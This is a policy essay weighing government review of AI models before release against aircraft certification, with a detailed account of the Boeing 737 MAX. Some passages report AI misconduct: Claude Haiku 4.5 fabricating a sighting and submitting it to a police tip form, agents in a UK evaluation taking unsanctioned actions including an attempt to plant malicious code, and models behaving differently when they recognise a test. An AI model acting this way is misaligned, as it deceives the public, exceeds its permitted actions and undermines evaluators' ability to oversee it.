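Officials completed the framework for voluntary reviews by the order's deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on it three days later. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before the day of the briefing. Semafor expected the framework to resemble evaluations already under way.

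The administration did not publish the framework. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that, as of 10 September, outsiders still could not tell what standards the government was asking companies to meet. Neither the government nor the company has to release the results of a review or even disclose that one took place. Altman volunteered that OpenAI had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive". The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) listed which models it covers among the unanswered questions.

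Outsiders therefore can't check whether the reviews use the full 30 days, finish in a week or overrun. They also can't tell whether officials treat companies equally. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the preview largely left out developers of open-source models. A developer that has not seen the framework can't prepare for it, so even a short review may be harder for a newcomer than for an established company.

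There is a reasonable case for keeping the test questions secret, because a developer that knew them could train a model to do well on those questions and little else. That is not a reason to hide the areas tested, the procedure or the consequences of a poor result. A driving examiner, for example, can publish the faults that fail a candidate while keeping the route secret.

### Hassabis's standards body

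Hassabis published his plan in mid-July, soon after the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. He proposes an organisation modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that polices Wall Street firms, is funded by them and overseen by the government. AI developers would fund the new organisation, and independent technical experts would hold a majority on its board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

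Under Hassabis's proposal, developers would at first voluntarily submit their models for up to 30 days of assessment before release. Once the assessment had proved effective and robust, he wants the government to require models to pass it before they can be deployed in the US market. The voluntary stage would give reviewers time to learn which tests work before their verdict could block a product. The rules would cover frontier models from any country, open or closed, but exempt start-ups and academic systems. TechCentral, a South African news site, points out that he does not explain how the assessment body would compel Chinese developers to take part.

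Within a day, Altman, Microsoft's Satya Nadella and xAI's Elon Musk had expressed support. Amodei agreed with the direction but still preferred a federal agency. Tom Wheeler, a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, objected more fundamentally to voluntary review. He noted that comparable international bodies in finance worked because countries or firms that ignored them faced real penalties.

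The administration seemed receptive at first. Bessent had helped develop a proposal for a FINRA-style regulator that would report to the Securities and Exchange Commission, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it in July. Sacks was less enthusiastic. After the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled a strong new model that month, he complained that America was "tying itself in knots", partly by pushing for government approval of AI.

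By September, the president was publicly dismissing the need for outside checks. Trump wrote in a post, Gadinis reports, that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. According to FedScoop's *Treasury’s Scott Bessent says no liability exemptions for AI labs*, Bessent told a House committee the next day that the best guarantee of safety was to hold developers liable for what they build, and he warned against letting large labs capture their regulator.

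On 29 September, Trump unveiled a voluntary accord signed by the leaders of six companies, including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes its four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external evaluator, and a committee of independent directors. None is a government review before release, and the accord is not legally enforceable. Trump also said he was considering a ten-member committee to oversee AI safety, but did not specify how it would work. In late November, Tam's *United States* still described federal policy as largely voluntary.

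### Thirty days and twenty business days

The American order sets a maximum period of government access, while the European Union's code of practice describes a minimum amount of time for a model's evaluators. The two periods are almost the same length, since the code's 20 business days come to 28 calendar days.

| | US executive order | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Up to 30 days | At least 20 business days |
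| What it measures | Government access before release to trusted partners | Time for most evaluation methods |
| A two-week review | Within the limit | Too short for most methods |
| A two-month review | Over the limit | Long enough for most methods |

The two figures also address different problems, since a ceiling limits how long a slow government can delay developers, and a floor stops a developer in a hurry from giving evaluators too little time. Under the code, evaluators also need adequate staff, computing power and access to the model, without which 20 days are of little use. The code relaxes some requirements for models similar to ones already assessed.

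Neither document gives the reasoning behind its number. The known history of the American figure is political. Trump worried about slowing American companies in their competition with China, the draft allowed 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. Thirty could be a reasonable compromise, but nobody has published evidence that the tests need 30 days. The European figure is better connected to the work because it refers to evaluation methods, but the code gives no calculation that favours 20 days over 10 or 40.

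A reasoned deadline would start from the time needed for the slowest test that the decision depends on, which may well be a trial with human participants. It would also allow time for the developer to correct a fault and for reviewers to test the model again. If reviewers find a serious weakness on day 25 of a 30-day review, the remaining five days may be too few. They would then have to release a model with a known weakness, extend the review or rely on an untested repair. A 30-day limit is easiest to defend for models that turn out to have no serious faults.

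### Ball's objection to a review without a standard

Ball thinks the American system was compulsory in practice from the start, whatever the order says. He accepts that the government's safety concerns are serious. His objection, published on 26 June while the restrictions on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 were still in force, is that nobody, including the officials, knew what a developer had to do to satisfy them. He predicted that officials would refuse every request to release a powerful model to the public until they had a standard that could reassure them it was safe.

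Ball doubted that a good standard would come soon. Senior officials had little experience of frontier AI, and the government's centre for AI standards had lost a newly hired director within days. He also warned that a standard written immediately might be irrelevant by September. Ball had a professional interest in the subject. Eight days earlier, FAI's *Dean Ball Joins OpenAI as Head of Strategic Futures* (2026) had announced that he would join OpenAI in July. He stated that the essay did not represent OpenAI's views, and his argument does not depend on who employs him.

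His prediction was too strong. The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 four days after he published, and OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol by mid-July. Officials agreed to both before they had completed the framework. So a review without a stated standard can end, and these two ended within weeks.

Negotiation ended the restriction, however. Anthropic described its talks with the government as having no rules, protocol or playbook. AI Central reports that co-founder Tom Brown replaced Amodei as lead negotiator, and that several news reports credited the change with turning a political confrontation into a technical review. If those reports are right, the length of the restriction depended partly on who was negotiating. Ball was right that companies could not predict when they would satisfy the government.

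One remedy is to decide in advance what happens if a review misses its deadline. The American AI Security Act, which Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler introduced on 10 November, would require the NSA to review covered models within 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. Developers could generally deploy a model only if they carried out the NSA's recommendations, but they could go ahead if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Aircraft makers have no equivalent right to proceed when their regulator is late.

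This rule would stop officials from delaying a model by doing nothing. But a slow or understaffed review would then put the public at risk instead of holding up the developer, since a dangerous model could go on sale because the NSA ran out of time. The rule would also answer only part of Ball's objection, because officials could meet the deadline with recommendations that the developer could not have foreseen.

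Hassabis's plan deals with this more directly. Reviewers would use a published protocol, and developers would fix flaws found after release through a managed process. TechCentral notes that the government would keep its export-control powers, so officials could still act outside the protocol, as they did in June. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, would let the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, but wants clear requirements for frontier models, compulsory disclosure and court review. Those limits matter because no written standard will cover every new danger. The FAA can similarly refuse an aircraft that meets every listed rule, but its applicants know most of the requirements before testing begins.

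Gadinis wants an independent board to write the standard and auditors to check that developers follow it. He would keep both away from federal officials because the president can now dismiss the heads of almost all agencies. His model is international accounting. The profession set up its standards committee in 1973, but the standards board did not become independent of the industry that funded it until 2001. AI developers release new models every few months, so they may go through many 30-day reviews before they have a comparable standard to meet.

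## The case against relying on approval before release

With a published standard, developers would know what they had to prove before releasing a model. Some critics doubt that any test before release could prove it. They argue that nobody can list in advance what people will do with a general-purpose model, and that AI lacks the kind of scientific theory that lets engineers draw conclusions about real crashes from a crash test. Either claim could be true without the other. Even with a complete theory of how models work, a regulator would not know what people will ask of them, and a model with a single known job could still fail at it unpredictably.

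### Uses that nobody can list in advance

Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued against certifying models from tests alone in *We don’t imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, a May 2026 opinion piece for Fortune. Regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task people might give a model, every tool it might use and every setting in which it might work. Stoica considers this practically impossible, partly because some of the tools will not exist when the tests take place.

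Stoica compares AI with people. Everyone is capable of crime, but the law does not lock everyone up as a precaution. For activities such as driving and medicine, it sets entry qualifications and then holds people responsible for the harm they cause. He therefore wants oversight to rest mainly on continuous, independent assessment of what AI systems do in real use, with testing before release as a baseline. Obligations would grow with a system's impact and autonomy, and companies that disclosed incidents and fixed faults quickly would have some legal protection.

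There is good evidence that regulators and developers fail to foresee uses. Tobey, Carr and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Challenge of Evaluating AI Products in Healthcare* that the European Union's AI Act treated general chatbots as a typical limited-risk product before it emerged that many people were using them as therapists. Brinsa (2026), in *Safe, as They See It*, describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page concerned an unsolved killing and had a form for sending tips to the Philadelphia police, so the model made up a sighting and submitted it. A spam filter caught the tip before it reached investigators. The model's instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not mention forms in general.

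Aviation largely avoids this problem by restricting use. A type certificate comes with operating limitations, and an airliner has one main job. *Certified Safe* proposes restricting AI models in a similar way, but a model approved for only a few tasks would lose much of the generality that customers pay for. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws its lessons from policing, explains that findings about an older, single-purpose system were useful to other organisations because the system did the same task there. With general-purpose AI, each organisation has to gather its own evidence after it starts using the system.

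Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an earlier version of this argument in their 2024 essay *AI safety is not a model property*. They argue that a model often lacks the context needed to determine whether a request is harmful. For example, a request to find flaws in software could come from its owner or from a thief. If so, tests of the model alone would miss much of what makes its use safe or dangerous. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, accepts part of this argument but maintains that some safety measures belong in the model and that deciding which ones takes skill.

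The argument is weaker when a review covers only a few catastrophic abilities. Evaluators can learn whether a model can help someone make a pathogen without listing all its uses. If skilled testers cannot get that help with the safeguards switched off, an ordinary user probably can't either, whatever the setting. Better tools could change this later, so a model that only just passes deserves less trust than one that passes easily. Evaluators have no similar shortcut for a model's tendencies. The false police tip required no unusual ability, and evaluators could have found such behaviour beforehand only by testing the model in a similar situation.

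Stoica's comparison with people also leaves more room for approval than his conclusion suggests. A surgeon may not operate until an examining body is satisfied, but Stoica does not say whether a model that failed the baseline test could still be sold. If it couldn't, his scheme would include release approval, and he would differ from Amodei mainly over how much to rely on it. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) notes that the EU's code of practice already requires monitoring after release, so such monitoring is less of an alternative than it first appears.

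Monitoring also requires someone to decide in advance what counts as harm. Help Net Security's *Audits for AI systems that keep changing* (2026) describes a European specification for continuous auditing, in which software repeatedly compares a system's logs and test results with thresholds that people have chosen. Those people can revise the thresholds after an unexpected harm, which is an advantage over a single test, but a member of the public will already have been harmed.

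Stoica has a large financial interest in the kind of assessment he recommends. He is co-founder and executive chairman of Arena, a company that ranks AI models by users' votes and sells evaluations to AI developers. Four months before his article, the company, then called LMArena, announced a funding round and said the industry agreed that AI could not scale responsibly without "transparent and continuous third-party evaluations" (LMArena, 2026). In October it raised another $200 million at a valuation of $3.1 billion (UA.News, *Arena raises $200 million at a $3.1 billion valuation*). It also told reporters that the world needs a neutral third party to measure how safe AI is in the hands of real people, and that Arena is now taking that role (Cadena 3, *La plataforma de IA Arena alcanza una valoración de 3.1 mil millones*). Fortune printed his position at Arena beside the article but did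 not mention what Arena sells.

His point about unforeseeable uses may still be true, and others without his interest make it too. His interest is a better reason to be cautious about his remedy than to doubt that point. In April 2025 a group of competitors alleged that Arena's work with developers had let those developers influence its rankings, which the company denied (TechRider's *LMArena, startup cofondat de un român, devine „unicorn”*). Developers have a motive to game any assessment that affects their sales, including a continuous one.

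### Whether the science exists

The second argument, made by Stanovsky, Keydar and colleagues (2025) in *Beyond Benchmarks*, is against regulation based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a method of scoring. Engineers can infer that a car that withstands a crash at 100 km/h should also withstand one at a lower speed, because they have a causal theory of how the result depends on speed, acceleration and the car's construction. Stanovsky and colleagues think drug regulation has a similar foundation, but they argue that nobody knows which variables matter for AI models.

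Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. Approval before release is worth relying on only if test results support sound conclusions about behaviour in use.
2. Test results support such conclusions only if a causal theory identifies what affects the product's behaviour.
3. No such theory exists for deep learning, the technique behind current AI models.
4. So approval before release cannot, for now, assure anyone that an AI model is safe.

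Small changes in how a request is written can change a model's score on a safety benchmark. Stanovsky and colleagues took 160 dangerous requests from an existing benchmark and wrote each in 20 ways that kept the meaning but altered details such as capital letters. They gave every version to 11 models and had another model judge the 35,200 answers. For most models, the safety score varied by at least 5% between the best and worst wording, and for one, Mixtral 8x7B, by as much as 20%. Some models refused a request in one form and answered it in another.

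These were fairly small open models, so the figures may not hold for today's frontier models. An evaluator could also partly fix the problem by including all 20 wordings in the test. Stanovsky and colleagues would answer that wording is only the variable they happened to try. A crash engineer knows that speed affects the result and paint colour doesn't, but an AI evaluator has no theory of which variables matter.

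The second premise is too strong, because regulators have approved products when nobody understood how they worked. The US Food and Drug Administration approved lithium for mania in 1970, and researchers still disagree about how it works. Doctors used general anaesthetics for more than a century without a settled explanation of how they cause unconsciousness. A randomised trial can show that a drug helps even when nobody knows why, because chance decides which patients receive it, so the two groups should otherwise be much alike. The regulator can then expect similar results in later patients who resemble those in the trial.

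Thalidomide fits the argument even less well. Stanovsky and colleagues use it as a warning because the drug, sold for morning sickness, caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies, and the FDA then demanded much stricter trials. But the FDA did not need to know how thalidomide harmed the foetus to demand better evidence. In 1998 it approved the drug for a complication of leprosy, under strict controls to prevent use in pregnancy, and researchers did not identify the main protein through which it causes birth defects until 2010.

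A better second premise would require either a causal theory or a test sample that represents real use. This is hard for a defender of AI certification to provide. Developers can sample real conversations and measure how a model behaves on average, but people trying to get round a safeguard do not send average requests, and they will keep rewording a request until something works. Drug trials do not have this problem, because patients' bodies do not search for ways to make a drug fail. Developers also adjust their models until they pass, and Stanovsky and colleagues note that this can make even a hidden benchmark a poor guide to new cases. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Finally, a frontier model may have a successor within three months, and the original test results may not apply to it, whereas lithium is the same substance it was in 1970.

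So the argument shows that a pass is weak evidence, especially about rare failures and deliberate attacks, but not that it is no evidence. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes benchmarks as proxies that are useful to the extent that scores track success outside the test. Researchers can check this by comparing scores with later performance, even without a theory of why the two match. Evaluators interviewed for NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) took a similar position. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control, said it is very difficult to learn much from test results about behaviour outside the specific test settings. He still thought there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat on tasks to pursue a long-term goal.

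*Closing the AI Trust Gap* (2026) argues for independent certification but concludes that established methods cannot measure what would have to be certified. Aviation has run into the same difficulty with AI inside aircraft. EUROCAE and SAE, which write aviation standards, concluded that traditional design assurance (evidence from how a system was specified, built and checked) is not enough by itself for machine learning. If the theory needed to assess these systems is missing, a longer review using the same tests will not supply it.

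Stanovsky and colleagues would regulate uses instead of models. In areas where a malfunction would be too serious, such as medical devices or border control, a human would have to oversee the AI and take responsibility for the result, however well the model had scored. Products in other areas would carry warning labels like those on cigarettes. This is sensible for malfunctions, which are their stated concern, but it does little against misuse, because a person using a model to design a weapon is also the human overseeing it.

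### Harms that nobody can reverse

Both arguments favour oversight after release. The main reply is that such oversight may come too late. Common Dreams' *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece from October 2026, points out that liability insurance, bonds and compensation funds all depend on someone being able to pay for the harm afterwards. If a catastrophe kills most of its victims, nobody can compensate them. A pathogen released with a model's help would keep spreading after the developer had corrected the model.

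The FAA can ground a fleet, and Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 worldwide in June because both ran on computers it controlled. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, or a thief copies them, other people can run the model on their own machines and remove its safeguards, and neither the developer nor a regulator can recall those copies. Stoica's continuous assessment might detect the resulting harm, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that detection helps only if someone can still intervene.

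So far, people have usually been able to intervene. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a cyber evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents took unsanctioned actions on the internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, but the project's human maintainer refused it. The institute stopped the runs within an hour of noticing unusual data transfers. Incidents like this support learning from experience, but only for failures of this size in systems that operators can shut down.

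Some tests must come before release, but a model can be stolen before then, so waiting until release is too late to prevent theft. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing at the point of release suits products that mainly endanger their buyers, such as cars and toys. The risk of irreversible harm is therefore at least as strong a reason for security and checks during development as for an approval at the end. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues would limit any intervention to development work that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, which would leave most ordinary uses to Stoica's kind of oversight.

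The need for a reliable test before release is not evidence that one exists. Requiring approval is easier to defend as a way to screen out dangerous models. If a model gives testers real help with a weapon, they know it can do so, even without a theory of deep learning. A test that finds no danger is much harder to interpret, so tests before release give stronger grounds for refusing a model than for approving one.

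### When a weak certificate does harm

Approval that screens out some unsafe models can still do harm if people treat it as a guarantee of safety. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) warns that a developer could win approval with high scores on a benchmark that is too easy, or that it has trained the model for, even if the model's real risks are quite different from what the scores suggest. A hospital might then drop its own checks, or a company might give the model access to systems it would otherwise have kept closed.

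Approval before release could do more harm than good if it leads customers to trust models with more hazardous work. Suppose, as an invented example, that 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test catches six of them without rejecting any safe ones. Four dangerous models then reach the market instead of ten. If customers give approved models more than two and a half times as much hazardous work as before, those four could do more harm than the ten would have done.

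That increase is plausible for a hospital or a bank, which may have been waiting for official reassurance. It matters much less for deliberate misuse, because a person trying to build a weapon does not care whether the model has a certificate. False confidence is therefore a stronger objection to certifying models as safe for general use than to blocking those that fail a test for catastrophic abilities, as long as developers and officials do not relax their own precautions when a model passes.

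People can already read too much into current evaluations. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological abilities, agreed to a five-day evaluation of OpenAI's Astra model before release and got four business days. A voluntary standard for evaluators says that at least 20 are often necessary. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit and disclosed this. Evaluators told NPR that the field has no standards for what such reports must include, so another evaluator in the same position could narrow its assessment without disclosing it.

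## What years of aircraft certification achieve, and what they missed on the Boeing 737 MAX

SecureBio needed more than four business days with Astra. Aircraft regulators usually have years, but they can still miss a fatal fault, as they did with the Boeing 737 MAX. The FAA approved the aircraft in March 2017, more than five years after Boeing applied. By March 2019, two of them had crashed, killing 346 people. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) reports that congressional staff then spent 18 months investigating and obtained about 600,000 pages of records. Few certifications have such a full public record of what the regulator knew and when.

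### Where the years go

Manufacturers rarely publish how long each part of a certification took. The time between first flight and approval gives a rough idea, because most of the work before the first flight is design and construction.

| Aircraft | First flight | Certificate | Interval | Reported testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing 787-8 | December 2009 | August 2011 | 20 months | 4,645 flight hours |
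| Airbus A350-900 | June 2013 | September 2014 | 15 months | About 2,600 flight hours |
| Boeing 737-8, the first MAX | January 2016 | March 2017 | 13 months | 297 flights that FAA staff flew or supported |
| Boeing 737-7 | March 2018 | August 2026 | Over 8 years | More than 1,000 hours, flight and ground combined |
| Boeing 777-9 | January 2020 | None by late November 2026 | Nearly 7 years so far | Unfinished |
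| Boeing 737-10 | June 2021 | October 2026 | Over 5 years | More than 2,000 flight hours and 1,000 ground hours |

Boeing applied to certify the 787 in March 2003, and about 80% of the certification period had passed before there was an aircraft to fly. Boeing had planned the first flight for 2007, but it ran short of fasteners, received unfinished sections from suppliers, went through a strike and had to strengthen the joint between the wings and the body. During the same years, Boeing and the FAA agreed on how to show that new features were safe. For example, the FAA wrote special conditions for the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries in 2007.

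Flight testing then found faults that the earlier work had missed. An electrical fire on a test flight in November 2010 halted test flights for about six weeks, and Boeing redesigned a power panel. The batteries passed, with Boeing estimating that a cell would vent less than once in 10 million flight hours. But two batteries failed in January 2013, when airlines had flown the 787 for fewer than 52,000 hours, and the FAA grounded the aircraft for three months.

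The 777-9 has spent longer in flight testing than either the 787 or the A350. In May 2021 the FAA declined to authorise official test flights because it did not consider the design mature. One reason was that the nose had moved without a command from the pilots during a test flight. The FAA gave the first authorisation in July 2024. The three-year delay was partly because the FAA was waiting for Boeing to supply data and fix problems. A month after the authorisation, Boeing found a damaged part in the engine mounting and stopped test flights until January 2025.

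The current obstacle is a seal inside the engine that wears out too soon. Until the engine's maker, GE Aerospace, tests and certifies a fix, the FAA will not authorise the tests that a twin-engine aircraft needs before it can fly more than 60 minutes from an alternative airport (*Boeing 777-9 впервые поднялся в воздух ещё в 2020 году* (2026)). Boeing's chief executive, Kelly Ortberg, told investors in September that some tests could move into 2027 (*Boeing erwartet weitere Verzögerungen bei 777X* (2026)). VietnamPlus' *Boeing thử nghiệm máy bay hai động cơ lớn nhất thế giới* reports that in early November one prototype was in Bolivia for thin-air tests at an airport 3,104 metres above sea level, and another was in Iceland for crosswind tests. ch-aviation's *Lufthansa keeps A340s longer as B777-9 delays extend to 2Q27* puts the first deliveries to Lufthansa in the second quarter of 2027, and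 Aviation Week expects certification to slip again (*Where Is The Boeing 777X?* (2026)).

Much of the time in aircraft certification goes on physical work, such as waiting for wind in Iceland, which more staff could not have shortened, or redesigning a seal, which they could have sped up only to a limited extent. The pace of flying also varies widely. The 737-10 averaged about one flight hour a day between its first flight and its certificate, while the 787 test fleet averaged more than seven.

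Agreeing on what counts as proof also takes some of the time. Boeing says it submitted tens of thousands of pages and held many hours of formal meetings with the FAA for the 737-10. When the 737-7 won approval after what the FAA (2026) called "almost a decade of extensive review", Boeing (2026) said it now understood the latest requirements better and expected to develop future aircraft faster. Boeing would not expect that gain if testing had taken up all the time.

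Daniel Elwell, then the FAA's acting head, told senators in March 2019 that the agency's staff had worked 110,000 hours on certifying the first MAX. That is about seven times the estimate for a business jet. To match it in a month, an AI regulator would need nearly 700 people, compared with 100 for the business jet estimate.

### How engineers check airborne software

Test flights can cover only a small part of what an aircraft's software might do, so the FAA relies on design assurance. The main standard is DO-178C, which the standards bodies RTCA and EUROCAE completed in 2011 and the FAA accepts as a means of compliance.

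Engineers first work out what would happen to the aircraft if each function failed. The worst outcome determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives the developer must meet. For some objectives, someone other than the author must check the work.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives that need an independent check | Code that tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
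| A | Catastrophic: deaths of most people on board, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every statement and decision, and each condition's separate effect |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, possibly with a few deaths | 69 | 18 | Every statement, and both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or a much heavier workload for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
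| D | Minor | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

The developer writes requirements for the software and links each one to the code that implements it and to the tests that check it. A reviewer can follow the links in both directions. The developer must remove any code that serves no requirement or justify keeping it. Engineers write the tests from the requirements and then measure which parts of the code the tests ran (structural coverage). If some code never ran, a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code should not be there.

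Level A requires the most thorough coverage. Suppose a program moves part of the tail only if the nose is too high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off. One test with all three conditions true would run the statement that moves the tail. Adding a second test, in which the tail stays still, would cover both outcomes of the decision. At Level A, engineers must also show that each condition can change the outcome by itself, which takes at least four tests: one with all three conditions true, and one with each condition false in turn.

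The program could pass all four tests and still crash an aircraft whose sensor reads 20 degrees too high, because it would be responding correctly to a false reading. Compliance with DO-178C is strong evidence that software meets its requirements, but other engineers must decide whether those requirements are safe and how severe a failure would be. If they underestimate the severity, the software may get fewer checks and the equipment around it fewer safeguards.

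### How MCAS passed

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing placed them further forward and higher, which made the nose rise too easily in some manoeuvres. The FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains that Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to keep the handling consistent with earlier models. MCAS pushed the nose down by turning the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

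In Boeing's first design, MCAS worked only in unusual manoeuvres at high speed. It activated only when both the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) and the acceleration were high, and it could turn the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. During flight tests in 2016, Boeing found that the aircraft also needed help with handling at low speed. Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees and removed the acceleration requirement. A false reading from just one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could now set off MCAS in ordinary flight.

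Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure. Under the FAA's rules, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and engineers must show that a catastrophic failure is extremely improbable, which usually means no more than once in a billion flight hours. A major failure can be much more common, and a system whose failure would be major may be allowed to rely on one sensor. Boeing kept the classification after it gave MCAS more power.

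The classification depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement as a familiar emergency, in which the stabiliser turns by itself, and counter it within about four seconds. Boeing already had evidence against this assumption. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes a simulated failure in which one of Boeing's test pilots took 10 seconds to respond and considered the result catastrophic. Airline pilots were even less likely to react quickly, because Boeing had removed references to MCAS from their manuals.

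The FAA engineers who might have questioned all this did not know enough to do so. *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) says that Boeing did not give the FAA documents detailing the 2016 change. The agency's flight-test staff knew about it, but key certification engineers did not. *Watchdog highlights 'weaknesses' in FAA oversight, urges further reform* (Gates, 2021) adds that Boeing had not flagged MCAS as significant, and that the safety assessment it submitted left out the assumptions about pilots' reactions.

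Boeing had a commercial reason to play down MCAS. At a meeting in June 2013, its staff discussed how to present the system and worried that calling it a new function could mean more certification work and more pilot training. Airlines wanted to avoid the cost of simulator training, and Boeing had designed the MAX so that pilots of earlier 737s would not need it.

Delegation made the FAA less likely to notice problems with MCAS. The agency gave Boeing's authorised staff more of the certification tasks as the project went on, including, by the end, all of those for final approval (The Columbian's *Inspector General report details how Boeing played down MCAS*). The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) presents the findings of an international panel that included experts from nine foreign aviation authorities. The panel concluded that the FAA was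 too little involved, and knew too little about MCAS, to assess Boeing's proposals properly (AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report*, 2019). It also found "undue pressures" on the Boeing staff who made findings for the FAA.

### The crashes and the FAA's risk estimate

Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. A recently fitted sensor read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it, and five seconds later MCAS pushed it down again. This happened more than 20 times. Another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft the previous day, but an off-duty pilot in the cockpit helped them find the switches that cut power to the stabiliser. Trained pilots could therefore survive the failure, but Boeing's classification was sound only if almost every crew would do so, amid several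 other alarms and without having heard of MCAS.

The FAA issued an emergency directive on 7 November that told pilots how to respond but did not mention MCAS by name. On 3 December its staff estimated that, without a change to the software, a fleet of some 4,800 aircraft would have about 15 fatal crashes over its life of about 45 years. That is an average of one crash every three years, even though they assumed that 99 crews in 100 would handle the failure correctly.

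The FAA let the MAX keep flying because Boeing was working on new software and the agency judged the risk acceptable until the software was ready. In January 2019, seven years after Boeing's application, the FAA began its first detailed analysis of MCAS. The Columbian reports that several of the agency's engineers told investigators this was when they first saw a full picture of how the system worked.

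Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, 97 days after the risk estimate, and killed all 157 people on board. Its pilots had cut power to the stabiliser, as the directive instructed, but at high speed they could not turn it back by hand. They restored power, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

### Twenty months on the ground

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2020) gives dates for the main stages of this second review, which was much more sceptical than the original certification.

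Investigators initially identified seven safety issues, and the FAA (2021) review of the redesign lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated commands from MCAS first. Boeing initially planned a fairly limited software change. But in June 2019, FAA pilots in a simulator found that a fault in a flight control computer could also push the nose down, and that a pilot might not recover in time. Boeing then rewrote the software to use both of the aircraft's flight control computers at once. The first round of tests on how the new design handled failures ended in November 2019, and the last in August 2020.

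Several important steps were short. Crews from four airlines did the workload tests in one week in December 2019. The certification flights also took place within a week, beginning on 29 June 2020. The FAA received Boeing's final design documents on 16 October and approved the design 32 days later. The US government and Demis Hassabis chose almost exactly the same period for reviews of AI models, but FAA staff had already been studying the redesign for well over a year.

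Auditors checked whether Boeing had correctly turned the safety requirements into code. Regulators from Brazil, Canada and Europe helped the FAA test new pilot training, and the public could comment on both the design and the training. A board of experts who had not worked on the original certification reviewed each proposed change. In the approved design, MCAS compares readings from both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle becomes too high, and cannot overpower a pilot who pulls back on the controls.

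Even this review was not fully independent. Investigators for the Senate Commerce Committee concluded that Boeing had inappropriately influenced FAA simulator tests of how quickly pilots reacted to an MCAS failure. Those tests were meant to check the assumption about pilots' reactions that had proved wrong in both crashes.

### Whether more years would have helped

Boeing changed MCAS about a year before the FAA approved the aircraft, which was enough time to reassess one function. Testing ordinary airline crews in a simulator for a few days, with a false sensor reading and all the alarms it would set off, would probably have exposed the faulty assumption. Nobody ran that test because Boeing considered the question settled and the FAA did not know the question existed. If the FAA had taken two more years with the same documents, it would very likely have approved the same design.

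The Transportation Department's inspector general reached a similar view in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight*. The FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The FAA's guidance dealt poorly with new technology in old designs, and its delegation arrangements did not make Boeing's authorised staff independent enough. More time would not have corrected these weaknesses, but it might have helped engineers in the FAA's Boeing office, who the inspector general found were struggling to balance certification work with oversight of the company.

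The later MAX models provide better evidence for the value of time. While testing the 737-7, Boeing discovered that the engine anti-ice system could overheat the engine inlet and weaken the structure around it. The MAX aircraft already in service had the same system, so the first certification had missed this too. Similarly, the FAA found the computer fault in the June 2019 simulator session only because it had kept testing after Boeing proposed its first repair. In both cases the extra time was useful because people spent it on new tests of the physical aircraft or its systems.

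A longer process can also worsen the information a regulator receives. Boeing's staff played down MCAS partly to avoid more certification work. The more time and money a manufacturer stands to lose by declaring a change, the stronger its motive to present the change as minor. A regulator can counter this by penalising concealment or by quickly reviewing late changes that the manufacturer openly discloses. A fixed minimum period would neither penalise concealment nor speed up those reviews.

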